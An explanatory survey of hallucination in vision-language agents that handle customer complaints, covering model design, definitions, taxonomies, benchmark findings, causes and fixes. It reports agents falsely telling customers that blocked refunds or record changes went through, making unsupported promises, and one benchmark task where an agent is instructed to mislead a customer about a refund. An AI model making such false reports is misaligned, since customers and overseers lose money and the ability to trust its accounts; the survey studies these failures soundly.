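# Hallucination in vision-language models that serve customers, and how their outputs are validated

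## Vision-language agents in customer service, and what counts as a hallucination

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Companies use these models to answer customers who send a picture with their question, such as a photo of a broken product, a receipt, or a screenshot of an error message. Some companies also connect the model to their own systems so that it can look up an order or issue a refund. A model that can take such actions is called an agent.

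Vision-language agents sometimes assert things that the picture, the company's records or its rules do not support, and these statements are commonly called hallucinations. Researchers borrowed the word from psychology, where it means perceiving something that is not there, and they have never quite agreed on what it covers.

Pictures are a growing part of customer service. Maio and Bollinger (2026) report in *Perception, then policy* that 11.9% of conversations on Gladly, their company's customer-service platform, include an image or a PDF, 3.3 times as many as a year earlier. Images are probably more common in complaints and returns. In *Mix-Ecom* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks built from real service conversations at an online retailer, 76.9% of the after-sale tasks include customers' photos. These after-sale tasks need about seven tool calls on average, and 70.3%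 of them end with a change to the company's database. The tasks were not selected at random, so these figures describe the test rather than all complaints. Amazon's cloud division now sells customer-service software with agents that predict returns and process refunds (PYMNTS, *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds*, 2026).

### From a photo to a sentence

A computer stores a colour photo as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The first part of a vision-language model, the image encoder, turns that grid into a sequence of vectors, or lists of numbers, that the later parts can calculate with. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes a common design in which the encoder cuts the image into square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels. It puts the 768 numbers of each patch into one list, multiplies the list by a matrix learned in training, and adds a vector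 that marks the patch's position. Further layers then update each patch's vector using the vectors of all the others, so the model can represent a dark line running across two patches as a single crack. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens.

A picture of 640 by 640 pixels yields 1,600 patches. Smaller patches keep more detail but require more computation. This detail matters for receipts because, when the printed digits are only a few pixels high, one patch covers several of them and an 8 differs very little from a 3.

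The language model that writes the reply is usually trained separately on text, and its vectors differ from the visual tokens in length and format. A connecting part links the two. The simplest is a projection layer, which converts each visual token into a vector like those the language model uses for words. Vo also describes two more elaborate designs. Flamingo leaves the original language model unchanged and inserts new layers that feed it information from the visual tokens. BLIP-2 adds a small network that first condenses the image into a compact set of tokens.

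The language model then writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. If v stands for the visual tokens and t₁ to tₙ for the tokens of the text, the probability of the whole text is a product:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) × p(t₂ | t₁, v) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v)

At each step the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats. Both the picture and the preceding words influence each choice. The influence of the words includes the language prior, which is the model's tendency to favor continuations that are likely from the text alone. For example, after "the glass has cracked near the", some continuations are likely whatever the photo shows. No step in this process compares the finished sentence with the picture.

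### From a model to an agent

An agent puts this model inside a loop. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) breaks one turn of the loop into steps. The agent collects an observation, such as a customer's message and photo. It retrieves relevant information from its memory, such as earlier messages and the company's refund rules. The model proposes an action, such as a reply, an order lookup or a refund. A verifier (a model, program or person that checks a claim or action against evidence) accepts or rejects the proposal. Software then carries out the accepted action, and the agent stores the outcome in memory for the next turn.

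Xu defines an agent system as a tuple (π, M, T, V, E) of the policy that chooses actions, the memory, the tools, the verifiers and the environment. The verifiers are a required part of this definition. Xu also counts payments among the high-risk actions that should trigger more checking or a person's confirmation.

Commercial products process the image in a separate step. The help page for Fin, Intercom's customer-service agent, describes a vision model that writes a structured description of each image, including any text, reference numbers and product details. Fin adds the description to the chat history and uses that history to respond. Gorgias' *How AI Agent uses Vision to understand images* describes a similar process and gives companies sample instructions, including one to offer a replacement or refund, in line with the refund policy, if the photo clearly shows damage.

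Maio and Bollinger argue for a stricter division of labour. At Gladly, the client company writes plain questions in advance, such as whether anything is leaking or which product is shown. A vision tool answers them, and the company's own rules determine what happens next. They argue that a model trained to judge damage claims ends up with the refund policy inside it, where nobody can read it, or change it without training a new model. The division is less clean than they suggest, because their tool also grades how bad the damage is. They accept that this grade depends on the product, since a hairline flaw is severe on a lens but a scuff is not severe on a cast-iron pan.

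When a written description replaces the photo, any mistake in the description is passed on as ordinary text. The final reply can then fully match the chat history but be wrong about the picture.

### A cracked kettle and five wrong replies

Suppose a customer writes to a shop on 5 December, with two photos attached: "My kettle has cracked. Can I have a refund?" One photo shows a glass kettle with a single crack down from the rim; the base is visible and intact. The other shows a receipt for $45 dated 8 November. The shop refunds any product that breaks within 30 days of purchase, and 27 days have passed. A correct agent issues the refund, waits for the payment system to confirm it, and tells the customer.

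| Wrong reply | Evidence it should rest on | What that evidence holds | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is also a crack across the base." | The photo of the kettle | An intact base | Hallucination |
| "Your receipt shows 3 November, so the 30 days are over." | The photo of the receipt | 8 November | Hallucination, through misreading |
| "We only refund kettles in their original box." | The shop's rules | No such condition | Hallucination |
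| "I have refunded $45 to your card." | The log of the agent's actions | No completed refund | Hallucination |
| "This kettle holds 1.7 litres and also comes in black." | The product record | Exactly that | Irrelevant answer |

The errors do very different amounts of harm. The error about the cracked base doesn't affect the outcome, since the kettle qualifies anyway. One wrong digit on the receipt causes a valid claim to be refused. The customer who was promised a nonexistent refund will probably wait for the money before writing again.

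Models do produce replies like the fourth one. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in a simulated company where software blocked every change an agent attempted. In most tasks, the model received an error message stating plainly that nothing had changed. False claims about an action or a record were still the most common violation, appearing in 290 of 2,304 answered runs, and every model made at least one. Typically, the model told a customer or colleague that a blocked change had gone through.

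### False and unsupported

A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that the relevant evidence does not support. A claim is grounded if it rests on the evidence it purports to report. The relevant evidence depends on the claim: the picture for how a product looks, the company's records for an order, its rules for who gets a refund, and the action log for what the agent has done. Validation should test each checkable claim separately, because one sentence can contain several. For example, "I can see the crack and have refunded you" needs to be checked against the photo for the crack and the log for the refund.

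A claim that its source doesn't support can still be true. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. In one of their examples, a summary reports that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, while the source article mentions trials but not China. The added detail may well be true. They therefore distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with the provided source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world.

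*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination by falsity. Under this definition, an evaluator should specify three things before calling an output a hallucination, namely a reference world (the facts that count as true for the task), a view (the part of that world the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source wins when two disagree). A truth function T then labels each claim true, false or unknown. An output for an input x is a hallucination if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in the output; unknown claims do not count.

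The paper's opening example shows why the reference must be chosen before an answer can be judged a hallucination. A model receives a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked for his address, the model replies that he is fictional and has none. This answer is wrong as a summary of the passage but correct about the real world.

How much the two tests differ seems to depend on whether the evidence is complete. In another example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, an agent sets out to click a "Submit" button on a web page whose code contains only "Confirm Payment" and a cancel button. The code lists every button, so the claim that a "Submit" button exists is false, not merely unknown. Similarly, if a refund is missing from a reliable log of refunds, it did not happen. The same is more or less true of a rule missing from a rulebook. A photo of a kettle,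 however, is incomplete evidence because it doesn't show the far side. A company's choice of test therefore matters a good deal for claims about pictures, but hardly at all for invented rules and unissued refunds.

The test of support suits customer service better than a test of truth. When the agent drafts its reply, the shop's only evidence about the kettle is two photos and some files, so a check before the reply goes out can only compare the draft with those. The test also applies to promises such as "Your replacement will arrive on Friday", which a checker cannot yet establish as true or false but can compare with the shop's records. Sadon and colleagues found promises, dates or credits without any record behind them in 93 runs.

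The test flags some statements that are true and useful. Ji and colleagues point out that unsupported additions can be helpful, and that they are more acceptable in dialogue than in summaries. The test flags fewer of these statements when each claim is checked against evidence suited to its subject. For example, a remark that glass can crack under sudden heat should be checked against general knowledge, because the customer's photo has no bearing on it.

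### Neighbouring errors

The reply about the kettle's capacity is true, and the product record supports it, but it fails because the customer asked about a refund. A reply is irrelevant if it doesn't address the question and hallucinated if the evidence doesn't support it, and it can be both. A checker that only compares claims with the product database would pass this reply.

Misreading can cause hallucination. The model misread one digit of the date on the receipt, but it invented the crack in the base, which is not in the photo. Both claims lack support, so both count as hallucinations once the agent asserts them. If the agent had first asked the customer to confirm the date, it would have misread the receipt without hallucinating. The difference between misreading and invention is worth recording because the remedies differ. A sharper photo may well correct the wrong digit, but there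 is less reason to expect it to prevent the invented crack.

An agent's answer can be faithful to its source and still be wrong if the source is outdated. Suppose the shop has cut its refund period from 60 days to 30, but one help page still gives 60. If the agent has only that page and repeats the old figure, the fault lies with whoever maintains the page, and checking the answer against the page won't reveal the error. If the agent can also see a newer page with the 30-day period, and the shop has specified that the newer page takes precedence, repeating the old figure is a hallucination because it is no longer supported.

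Sadon and colleagues tested such a conflict. The company's ticketing system listed a customer's ticket as solved, but messages planted in the staff chat said that someone had reopened it. Sixteen of the 19 models reported the ticket as open, in 47 of 57 runs. In the benchmark, these runs count as following a planted record, which is a separate category from false claims. In one run, the note attached to the wrong answer mentioned that the ticketing system still showed the ticket as solved.

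Whether a statement is deceptive depends on how it came about. In one task of the same benchmark, the operator's instructions forbid the agent to tell customers that the company has denied a refund. The agent must instead say that the request is with the finance department, although nobody has sent it there. A check against the log would catch this statement as it would any other unsupported one. But the agent's perception and memory worked correctly. It made the false statement because the operator told it to, so the fix is to change the instructions. An agent can also deceive without saying anything false, since one instructed to stall could do so using only true remarks about products.

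Without an instruction on file, it is harder to tell why a model made a false claim. When a model receives an error message and then reports success, the transcript shows the contradiction but not whether the model lost track of the message or claimed success despite it. Sadon and colleagues grade the statement rather than its cause, which is probably sensible. If a model submits a change and announces it in the same turn, they do not count the announcement as a false claim, because the model has not yet received the refusal.

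### Four hard cases

The first is a lucky guess. The receipt is too blurred to read, but the agent states 8 November and happens to be right. The claim is true but unsupported, so it is a hallucination by the definition above. Liu, Gangal and colleagues do not count it as one, and neither does the formula in *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which marks an agent's run as hallucinated only if its final answer differs from the correct one. Leniency has some merit, since this customer gets the right refund. But the same guessing will produce a wrong date for some later customer, and a company that counts only false answers will learn about the weakness only after it has cost somebody money.

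Suppose a customer uses an image editor to add a crack to a photo of a kettle, and the agent reports that the photo shows a crack. That claim is grounded in the image. If the agent instead says "Your kettle is cracked", it makes a claim about the kettle itself, which is false. Neither statement is a hallucination, because the photo supports the second claim as well as a photo can, and the error comes from the customer's fraud. This is still a reason to keep the agent's wording close to what the image shows. Maio and Bollinger want such wording from their tool, which can report that a picture looks more like one from the shop's own website than like a phone photo.

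Claims about what lies outside the photo are harder to classify. For example, a photo shows a kettle's cord running out of view towards a wall, and the agent writes that the kettle is plugged in. Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, would apparently count this as a hallucination, because their test requires every claim in an agent's step to be contained in the evidence or entailed by it. With the photo as the reference, Liu, Gangal and colleagues would label the claim unknown and would not count it as a hallucination.

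Requiring the photo to entail every claim seems too strict, because it would rule out many inferences that nobody minds, such as that a kettle full of water has a bottom. But it also seems wrong to allow every claim the photo leaves open. That would permit "the heating element is undamaged", which the photo gives no reason to believe and on which someone's safety might depend. Support has to come in degrees, and a workable standard is that the agent should state a claim flatly only if a careful member of staff with the same photo would, and write "probably" where that person would. Liu, Gangal and colleagues insist that "X is likely true" is a different claim from "X is true", though they can only test the hedged version with their framework if it includes something testable, such as a percentage.

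In the last case the photo never arrives. The customer writes "here is a picture of my cracked kettle", the upload fails, and the agent replies that it can see a crack near the rim. This is a mirage, a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. It is a hallucination even if the kettle does have a crack there, because the agent had no picture to base the claim on. The reply also implies that a photo arrived, which can be disproved from the log. Sadon and colleagues include two similar tasks, in which a customer asks the agent to confirm that a note or file has arrived and the correct answer is that it is missing.

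The agent could safely have written that the customer reports a crack, since the message itself supports that. An agent can also fail by not responding at all. Gorgias warns that its agent may not recognise a message that contains only an image, and the ticket can then close without a reply. The customer gets no help, but this is not a hallucination because the agent has asserted nothing.

### Where published taxonomies draw the line

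Research on agents uses the word "hallucination" much more broadly. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) defines agent hallucinations as "fictitious or erroneous operations" and sorts them by the stage at which they occur: reasoning, execution, perception, memory, and communication between agents. The unissued refund falls under execution, which covers claims to have completed a step that never took place. Memory includes reliance on outdated content, so using the old 60-day rule could count. Perception includes errors from faulty sensors, such as a distorted lens, so an agent that accurately describes a distorted image might still be counted as hallucinating.

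Taxonomies for models that handle images differ mainly in how they treat reasoning errors. *HalluScope* (2026) adopts 12 types of hallucination from an earlier benchmark, MHALO, and divides them into perception errors, which anyone can verify by looking at the image, and reasoning errors, which come from faulty inference, calculation or knowledge. Misread text is a perception error, while miscounting the days between two correctly read dates would be a reasoning error.

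*HalluClear* (2026), which covers agents that operate a screen, counts both invented buttons and disregarded instructions as hallucinations. Liu, Gangal and colleagues exclude disregarded instructions. If an agent understands its situation correctly but ignores the goal, they call this an instruction-following error, and if it chooses a bad action, they call this a planning error.

Three of the published tests, applied to variants of the kettle case, give these verdicts:

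| Case | Liu, Gangal and colleagues | *AgentHallu* | Badave and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports a refund that never happened | Yes | Yes, if the final result is wrong | Yes |
| It guesses a blurred date correctly | No | No | Yes |
| It skips a required check, and the refund is right anyway | No | No | Yes |
| It announces a correct decision that was another agent's to make | No | No | Yes |

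The last row looks odd for a shop with one agent because Badave and colleagues studied industrial systems in which several specialised agents share a job. In those systems, a correct statement from an agent without the authority to make it can mislead the others. *AgentHallu* counts a hallucination only when the final answer is wrong, but its categories include incorrect information that the user provided, so a customer's mistyped order number could count as the agent's hallucination.

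The reported hallucination rate depends on what counts as a hallucination. In *Beyond Final Answers*, human reviewers found hallucinations in 68.3% of the recorded runs, but they included skipped steps, so this figure cannot be compared with one from a test that counts only false claims. Even with the same five categories, an automated judge put the rate at 79.1%, and its agreement with the human reviewers was 0.456 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

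Sadon and colleagues grade runs by specific types of violation, such as false claims and unsupported promises, and do not use hallucination as a category. After a first version of the results, they settled several of the remaining borderline cases with written rulings, which reclassified 33 runs as violations and raised the violation rate of one model, Claude Opus 5.5, from 17% to 22%.

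## Why the models say what the picture does not show

The usual explanation for these errors makes four claims:

- The image encoder loses detail that the answer depends on.
- The language model fills the gaps with whatever the text makes likely.
- When the text and the picture conflict, the text often wins.
- Training and scoring reward a guess more than an admission of ignorance.

Each claim has some evidence and faces at least one serious objection. Lost detail seems to be the weakest explanation for why models report whole objects that aren't in the picture, but it may well explain why they misread dates and reference numbers.

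### Lost detail

If the encoder were mainly at fault, models would often fail to recognise what is in a photo. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of five models whose weights anyone can download, using two sets of 3,000 photos and four questions about each photo. For a baseball scene, three of the questions ask whether the picture contains a baseball bat (it does), a statue (it does not) and a baseball cap (it does not, although one would fit). The fourth asks what logo is on the cap, and a correct reply points out that there is no cap. The table gives the percentage of correct replies for the set whose object names came from human-checked labels.

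| Model | Visible object | Unrelated absent object | Likely but absent object | Question that assumes the absent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

All five models did well on visible objects and on absent objects unrelated to the scene, so the encoder usually passes on enough information to tell whether an object is there. Accuracy fell when the absent object suited the scene, and fell further when the question assumed the object was there. An example of such a question is a customer asking "What caused the crack in the base?" about a kettle whose base is intact.

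The result does not quite rule out the encoder as a cause. Software identified the absent objects, and in a baseball scene it is more likely to overlook a cap than a statue, so some of the replies marked wrong may be right. The test also provides little evidence about small print, because a digit on a receipt is much smaller than a baseball bat and one patch can cover several characters.

### What the text alone predicts

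Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, separate what the text contributes to an answer from what the picture adds:

log p(a | q, v) = log p(a | q, ∅) + A(v, q, a)

Here a is the answer, q the question, v the picture and ∅ the absence of a picture. The term log p(a | q, ∅) is the language prior. A, which they call the evidence advantage, is positive if the picture makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. The equation always holds because A is defined as the difference between the other two terms. It shows how an answer can be very probable with little or no help from the picture.

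When describing the kettle with a crack running down from its rim, the model might so far have written "The glass has cracked near the". The next-word probabilities below are invented, and the remaining probability is spread across other words.

| Next word | Probability from text alone | Probability with the photo | Log from text alone | Added by the photo | Log with the photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
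| base | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.51 | −0.29 | −0.80 |
| rim | 0.10 | 0.30 | −2.30 | +1.10 | −1.20 |

The text alone makes "base" six times as likely as "rim". The photo triples the probability of "rim" and cuts that of "base" by a quarter, which shifts the ratio towards "rim" by a factor of four. "Base" is still 1.5 times as likely, so a model that picks the most likely word gives the wrong answer, even though the photo moved both probabilities in the right direction.

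A clearer photo might favour "rim" by a factor of ten and reverse the result. Different wording from the customer could also reverse it. If the message had mentioned a crack at the rim, the prior would already favour "rim", and the model would probably give the right answer whether or not it used the photo.

The objection to blaming the prior is that it is usually right, as when it lets a model read a smudged "Novem er" as "November". Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* that the same prior supplies much of the general knowledge that makes these models useful, so suppressing it could make them worse at other tasks. Experiments described at the end of this section partly support this.

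### Answers about pictures that never arrived

Without a photo, a model has only its prior to rely on, and it should ask for the picture. In *Mirage*, a Stanford study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading models do. They wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories from chest X-rays to handwriting, and sent them with no picture attached. Another model, GPT-5, judged the replies. A reply counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

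The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd.

Asadi and colleagues then added a type of instruction common in evaluations: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." With it, most models produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time. The instruction was meant to keep answers close to the picture, but it also implies that a picture exists, which is probably why it backfired.

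The line "Number of attachments: 1" had a similar effect. The models produced fewer mirages in the companies' own chat apps than when accessed directly, until the researchers added that line. Customer-service software could easily create the same condition by telling the model about an attachment that had failed to upload.

The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model fills in the image most likely to accompany such a question, and that people mostly collect images that show something noteworthy. If so, when a refund request is missing its photo, the model should tend to describe a damaged product, which would favour paying the claim.

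#### Newer models

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, ran a related test on 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3. They showed each question with its proper picture, a black picture, a wrong picture from the same field and a wrong picture from another field. With an ordinary prompt, when the picture was black or wrong, Claude Opus 4.8 still answered 76% of the time, Kimi K3 92% and GPT-5.4 97%. These figures are the paper's mirage rates multiplied by 4/3, because the paper divides by all the questions, including the quarter with a proper picture.

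These figures are probably too high. The judge looked only for signs of uncertainty, so it counted a reply that confidently and correctly described the wrong picture as a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues compared this kind of judge with one that also received a caption of the picture. On their own set of models that had not been trained for the task, the mirage rate fell from 70–98% to 45–88% when the judge had the caption.

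The rates dropped sharply when Miah and colleagues asked each model to classify the picture as related, unrelated or blank before answering. Claude Opus 4.8 then accepted about 15% of the unsuitable pictures, Kimi K3 16% and GPT-5.4 24%. The two prompts are scored differently, so the drop is not exact, but it is large enough to show that these models can often detect unsuitable pictures but fail to act on this unless asked. Weaker models improved much less, and BLIP-2 still accepted every unsuitable picture.

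#### Do models ignore pictures they do receive?

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six standard tests of visual understanding. Four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, GPT-5.1 answered 48% correctly without images and 76% with them.

Part of this is luck, since one of the six tests consists of yes/no questions, and guessing would get half of them right. Part of it comes from clues in the questions. A small text-only model, trained on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed, beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. These results show that a model can score well on such tests without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that a model ignores an image when it has one, and the results do not show this.

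GPT-5.1 answered less accurately when researchers told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they left the image out without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without being told in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. The researchers infer that a model answering as if it had a picture draws on patterns that it does not use when it knowingly guesses. That may be so, but the comparison covers only one model, and the added instruction could have made it more cautious for other reasons.

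In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the same behaviour inside models that did have the image. They reworded each question several times and kept pairs in which one wording led the model to give much the same answer with and without the picture, while the other led it to respond that the picture was needed. They then trained simple classifiers to distinguish the two cases using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

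For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, one such classifier was right 72% of the time on radiology questions, where chance is 50%, and 96% of the time when it could compare the two members of a pair. The researchers found no such signal in the image encoder or in the layers that connect it to the language model, which fits the idea that the problem starts after the encoder.

The labels are only a rough guide, because a model that reads the picture correctly will give the same answer without it whenever the prior is right, and the method would call that a mirage. Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that in some mirages the model answers straight from the text, while in others it builds something like a false image internally, but they leave the causal test of that idea to future work.

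### Why training leaves the gap open

A model learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, which is the average of −log p for the correct answers in its training data. Ahmed and colleagues work out how much worse a model would do if it ignored every image. Write L for the loss and H for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answer is. The best possible model that uses the image has a loss of H(A | Q, V), and the best that ignores it has a loss of H(A | Q). The difference is:

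L(ignores the image) − L(uses the image) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The last term is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the question almost determines the answer, the term is small and a model can predict the answer nearly as well without the image.

In a collection of complaint photos, the answer to "Is this product damaged?" might be yes 95% of the time. The entropy of the answer is then −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits. A model that ignores the photos and always gives "yes" a 95% probability therefore loses at most 0.29 bits per question, on average, compared with a model that uses them. If half the products were undamaged, ignoring the photos could lose a full bit.

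They also argue that nothing in training discourages a mirage. Ordinary training data pairs each question with the correct picture, so the loss never depends on how the model responds to a blank or wrong one.

Researchers tested the effect of training examples by giving copies of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, different additional training. Some of the wrong pictures came from the same field as the question, and others came from different fields.

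| Additional training examples | Unsuitable pictures that led to a mirage | Proper pictures wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Proper pictures only | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Proper and blank pictures | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Proper, blank and wrong pictures | 6.1% | 22.2% |
| Proper pictures, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 0.4% |

The second row suggests that a company that trains a model on its own past conversations may well make mirages more common if nearly all of those conversations contain a suitable photo. The third row shows that the training generalized only narrowly. Mirages on blank pictures disappeared, but the model still produced them for 92% of the wrong pictures.

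These results strongly support the argument about missing examples, but the evidence for the argument about the loss is weaker. That argument led Ahmed and colleagues to add a training stage that rewards a model for distinguishing the correct picture from others. When they used a version of that stage on its own, the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 45% to 73%. They had predicted that the stage would not be enough by itself, but not that it would raise the rate. The version they used also differs from the one in their proof, and a trial of the version in the proof left the rate roughly unchanged.

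### When the words contradict the picture

Customers usually send a description of the problem along with a photo, and the two can disagree. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested ten models on such conflicts, using 5,500 questions about everyday photos, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. They paired each question in turn with text that supported the correct answer, text that supported a wrong answer, and irrelevant text, and they warned the models that the text might contain errors.

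To measure the bias, they took the questions that a model answered differently when given only the image than when given only the text. They then gave it both and recorded which answer it kept. The text preference ratio is the number of times it kept the text-based answer, divided by the number of times it kept either answer.

With misleading text added to everyday photos, the ratio was 86% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 83% for Claude Haiku, but 27% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude Sonnet. On documents, which are closer to a shop's receipts, misleading text cut the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B from 90.5% to 57.5%, that of GPT-4o from 85.0% to 73.6% and that of Claude Sonnet from 87.0% to 84.6%.

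The ten models in the study differed widely, which is the best reason not to assume that all vision-language models share this bias. The strongest model was hardly affected, and all ten are now old. Fang and colleagues also report that the bias is harder to find in stronger models when the conflict is simple. But size alone helps only a little. Among three LLaVA-NeXT models of 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, the largest still followed misleading text about everyday photos 68% of the time.

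Telling the model which input to rely on did not help much either. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text in 16.8% of cases when told to focus on the text and in 14.2% when told to focus on the image. Placing the text before the image strengthened the bias toward text, but a company can change that order.

A model is sometimes right to follow the text. A customer who writes that the receipt is from 8 November has probably read it more easily than the model can. A model should follow correct text more often than misleading text, but some do the reverse. Qwen2-VL-7B followed misleading text about everyday photos in 29% of conflicts and correct text in only 13%.

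Fang and colleagues tried to find the point at which the text overrides the picture. They used captions with a missing word. One caption, "Some women are playing __ on the beach", went with a photo in which the women play soccer and some men play volleyball. The text alone suggests volleyball. They also asked the models directly whether anyone was playing soccer, whether the women were, and whether the women were playing volleyball.

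When a model stuck with the wrong word, its answers to direct questions showed that it had usually recognised the soccer (64 to 93% of cases, depending on the model) and the women playing it (74 to 89%). But it rejected false pairings, such as women playing volleyball, in only 16 to 30% of cases. Models that overcame the prior rejected them in 53 to 61%. Many of the failures therefore involved agreeing to two incompatible descriptions of the same photo. This looks more like muddled perception than clear perception overruled by language.

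Models sometimes complete a caption wrongly even after answering all the direct questions correctly. Among items where a model got all those questions right, it completed the caption correctly 90 to 96% of the time when the prior was very strong and 93 to 98% when it was weaker. The gap ranged from 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points, and the largest gap is based on 142 items. Changing "holding up to her" to "holding in front of her" sometimes corrected a completion, although the photo and the answers to the direct questions stayed the same.

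For the kettle, this suggests that a correct answer to "Is the base intact?" is decent evidence that the full reply will describe the base correctly, though the reply could still be wrong. It also suggests asking the opposite question, "Is there a crack in the base?", because a model may answer yes to both.

### Credit for guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students facing hard exam questions. Most tests of AI give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a blurred digit on a receipt is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8, guessing earns half a point on average and declining earns none. A model tuned to do well on such tests will learn to guess.

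Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses c points. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the best-known tests to move toward this kind of scoring. They doubt that more hallucination tests would help much while the tests that dominate the rankings still reward guesses.

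They also argue that some false statements would arise even without this incentive. A model that cannot distinguish true statements from false ones in its training data will sometimes produce the false ones for purely statistical reasons. On this view, scoring explains why later training does not remove the errors.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale (2025)* makes the same argument and lists well-known tests that give no credit for uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. It adds that training can encourage confident errors more directly. Developers often train models with a reward model, a program that scores their replies. If that program gives higher scores to long and confident replies, the language model learns to produce them whether or not they are right.

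Changing the reward is a natural way to test this argument. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models (2026)* reports an experiment in which text-only models received some reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. So the incentive affects how often models guess, at least for text.

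It is less clear that a lack of credit for admitting ignorance explains errors about pictures. Ahmed and colleagues trained a model to decline unanswerable questions about proper pictures, but it still produced mirages for 77% of the unsuitable ones. Credit for admitting ignorance seems to help with missing photos only if the training includes them. The explanation also doesn't fit the agents that announced a change to a customer's record right after receiving an error message that it had failed, since they had nothing to guess.

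### What happens when researchers change the model

If the prior is the problem, weakening it should help. Contrastive decoding does this as the model writes, without any retraining. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives a general formula for the score of a candidate word w:

s(w) = a log p₊(w) − b log p₋(w)

Here p₊ is the normal prediction, p₋ is a prediction made with some evidence removed, and a and b are weights. One well-known version, visual contrastive decoding, adds noise to the image to get p₋.

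In the kettle example, if p₋ is the prediction from text alone and both weights are 1, the score is what the photo adds. That is +1.10 for "rim" and −0.29 for "base", so the model writes "rim". But the method can also choose an absurd word. If the photo raised such a word's probability from one in a billion to ten in a billion, the word would score +2.30 and be chosen over "rim". Practical versions therefore consider only words that are already plausible under the normal prediction.

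Khayatan and colleagues tried visual contrastive decoding on two models, and it helped little. LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected 7.7% of questions that assumed an absent object, up from 5.9%, but its accuracy on visible objects fell from 94.9% to 86.5%. Qwen2-VL-7B barely changed on the false assumptions and got worse at ruling out likely but absent objects. The comparison is slightly unfair, because this method sampled words according to their probabilities while the others always chose the most likely word. A deeper reason for the weak results may be that the correct reply, "there is no cap", is improbable with or without a clear image, so subtracting one prediction from the other cannot make it likely.

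#### Preference training

The same researchers had far more success with preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies. They used 20,000 examples. In many of these, the better reply pointed out that an object was absent, while the other accepted the question's assumption that it was there. The share of false assumptions that LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected rose from 5.9% to 83.5%, and the share that Qwen2-VL-7B rejected rose from 58.0% to 80.4%.

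This training changed only the language model, so the encoder must already have been supplying much of the necessary information. That is probably the strongest evidence against lost detail as the main cause of invented objects.

A model could also score well on false assumptions by denying everything, and the training pushed both models in that direction. Before the training, LLaVA-1.5-7B handled every question on a separate test about objects that were in the picture, but afterwards it handled only 76%. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the figure fell from 88% to 75%. The LLaVA model also rejected 71% of the false assumptions, up from less than 1%, so it was using the picture to some degree to tell true from false. But a shop that adopted such a model would see it deny more real cracks, as well as invent fewer.

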